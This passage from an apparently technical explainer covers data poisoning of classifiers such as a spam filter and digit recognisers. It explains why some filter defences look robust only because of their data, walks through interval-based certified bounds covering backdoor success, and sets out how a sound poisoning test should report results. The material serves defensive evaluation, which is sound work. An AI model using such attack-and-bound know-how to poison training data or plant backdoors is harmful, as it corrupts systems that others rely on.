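Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation, and seven data sets, three of them pairs of digits from the same collection, can't establish a cause. They do cite two results in support of a causal link, the exact result for one feature and a preliminary experiment on the digits 1 and 7, in which gradual changes to one factor gradually changed the vulnerability. They computed the ratios only on test examples that the clean model classifies correctly, which matters for the census data, where ratios computed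 on all test examples predict the final error but not the increase in error.

If the correlation does reflect a cause, some defences have been credited with robustness that comes from the data. Without a defence, known attacks with 3% poison raise the error on the digits 1 and 7 by only 2.4 points. A filter that keeps the increase below 2 points has therefore prevented almost nothing, although the classifier's final accuracy looks excellent.

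A filter can help by shrinking the region where poisoning points are permitted. When Suya and colleagues applied the two distance filters to Enron, the ratio of class separation to region width rose from 0.01 to 0.11, and the best attack raised the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without them. The attack kept most of its effect because the classes still overlapped heavily, and the ratio of separation to spread hardly changed.

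### Bounds that do not depend on the attacker's loss

The 2017 certificate requires a convex loss, which excludes neural networks, and it measures damage with the learner's own loss. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) removes both restrictions by tracking the parameters through training.

Their method keeps an interval for every parameter. At the start, each interval contains only the initial value. For each batch, the method works out the lowest and highest gradient that any permitted poison could produce from any parameters inside the current intervals. It then widens the intervals to include every possible update. At the end, the intervals contain every model that the attacker could have caused, so for any attack objective $J$

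$$\max_{\text{permitted data}} J(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \max_{\theta \in [\theta^L,\, \theta^U]} J(\theta)$$

The objective appears only in this last step. The tester can use the same intervals to evaluate the error rate, the loss and the success of a backdoor, without having to guess which loss the attacker maximised.

Suppose the spam filter trains on its four emails with the hinge loss and a step size of 0.5, starting at $w = 0$, and the attacker may flip one label before training.

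| Training steps | Weights the attacker can cause | Certified interval | Certified errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 to 1.5 | none |
| 3 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 2.25 | no guarantee |

After two steps, every weight in the interval is positive, so the filter classifies all the clean emails correctly. A certificate for the hinge loss would be weaker, because the loss at $w = 0.25$ is 0.625, which is compatible with two mistakes out of four.

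After three steps, the interval includes zero and the method loses its guarantee, although the attacker still can't cause any errors. The method combines the worst gradient with every weight in the interval, including combinations that no single flipped label could produce. With many parameters, the intervals are also wider than necessary because the method picks the worst poisoned examples separately for each parameter, while a real attacker has to use the same examples for all of them.

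Sosnin and colleagues apply the method to neural networks, using data from energy consumption, medical imaging and autonomous driving. The method covers attackers who alter a limited number of examples by a limited amount, and attackers who add or remove whole examples. When attackers can add or remove examples, the learner has to clip each example's gradient to a maximum size, because otherwise a single example could move the parameters without limit. The guarantee assumes fixed initial weights and a fixed order of the data.

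The mixed-integer program that Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues published in 2026 avoids this slack and would find the exact range for the spam filter, 0.5 to 1. But its exact results are limited to small linear models, so testers have to accept looser intervals for neural networks.

### What a sound test reports

Two published studies used similar linear SVMs on Enron with 3% poison. Together, their results come close to a complete test of a defence.

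| Defence | Attack | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.9% |
| None | Best of four (Suya and colleagues) | 34.8% |
| Two distance filters | Best attack (Suya and colleagues) | 28.8% |
| Loss filter | Min-max without decoy parameters (Koh and colleagues) | 10.0% |
| Best of five filters | Min-max with decoy parameters (Koh and colleagues) | 23.7% |

The loss filter appears to prevent about 25 points of error when tested against the attack without decoy parameters, but at most about 11 points against the attack with them. Both estimates depend on knowing that the undefended error is 34.8%. Without that figure, a reader couldn't tell whether a low error under attack came from the filter or from the data.

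The tester should also recompute the poison for the defence being evaluated, taking into account the filter, the learner's actual loss, the penalty and the length of training. The filter should estimate its settings from the poisoned data. Otherwise the loss filter can benefit from a mismatch that a careful attacker would remove. The test should also include attacks computed on smoother stand-ins for the victim, since these sometimes do more damage than attacks computed on the victim itself.

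Running several attack objectives takes more computing time but can't weaken the result, because the highest error found by any of them is still a valid lower limit on the worst-case error. For neural networks, where a single attack can take days, the tester may have time for only two or three. Ordinary cross-entropy and a loss that favours examples near the decision boundary would be a sensible pair, because they focus the attack on different examples. For each attack, the tester should report the clean loss and the error rate, so that readers can tell a poor objective from a failed search.

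A tester who can compute a certificate should report it next to the strongest attack and state the quantity it bounds, the poisoning budget, and whether the filter uses estimated or true class centres. For the digits 1 and 7 with 30% poison, the certified error is at most 7% when the filter uses true centres, but the measured error is 40% when it uses estimated ones.
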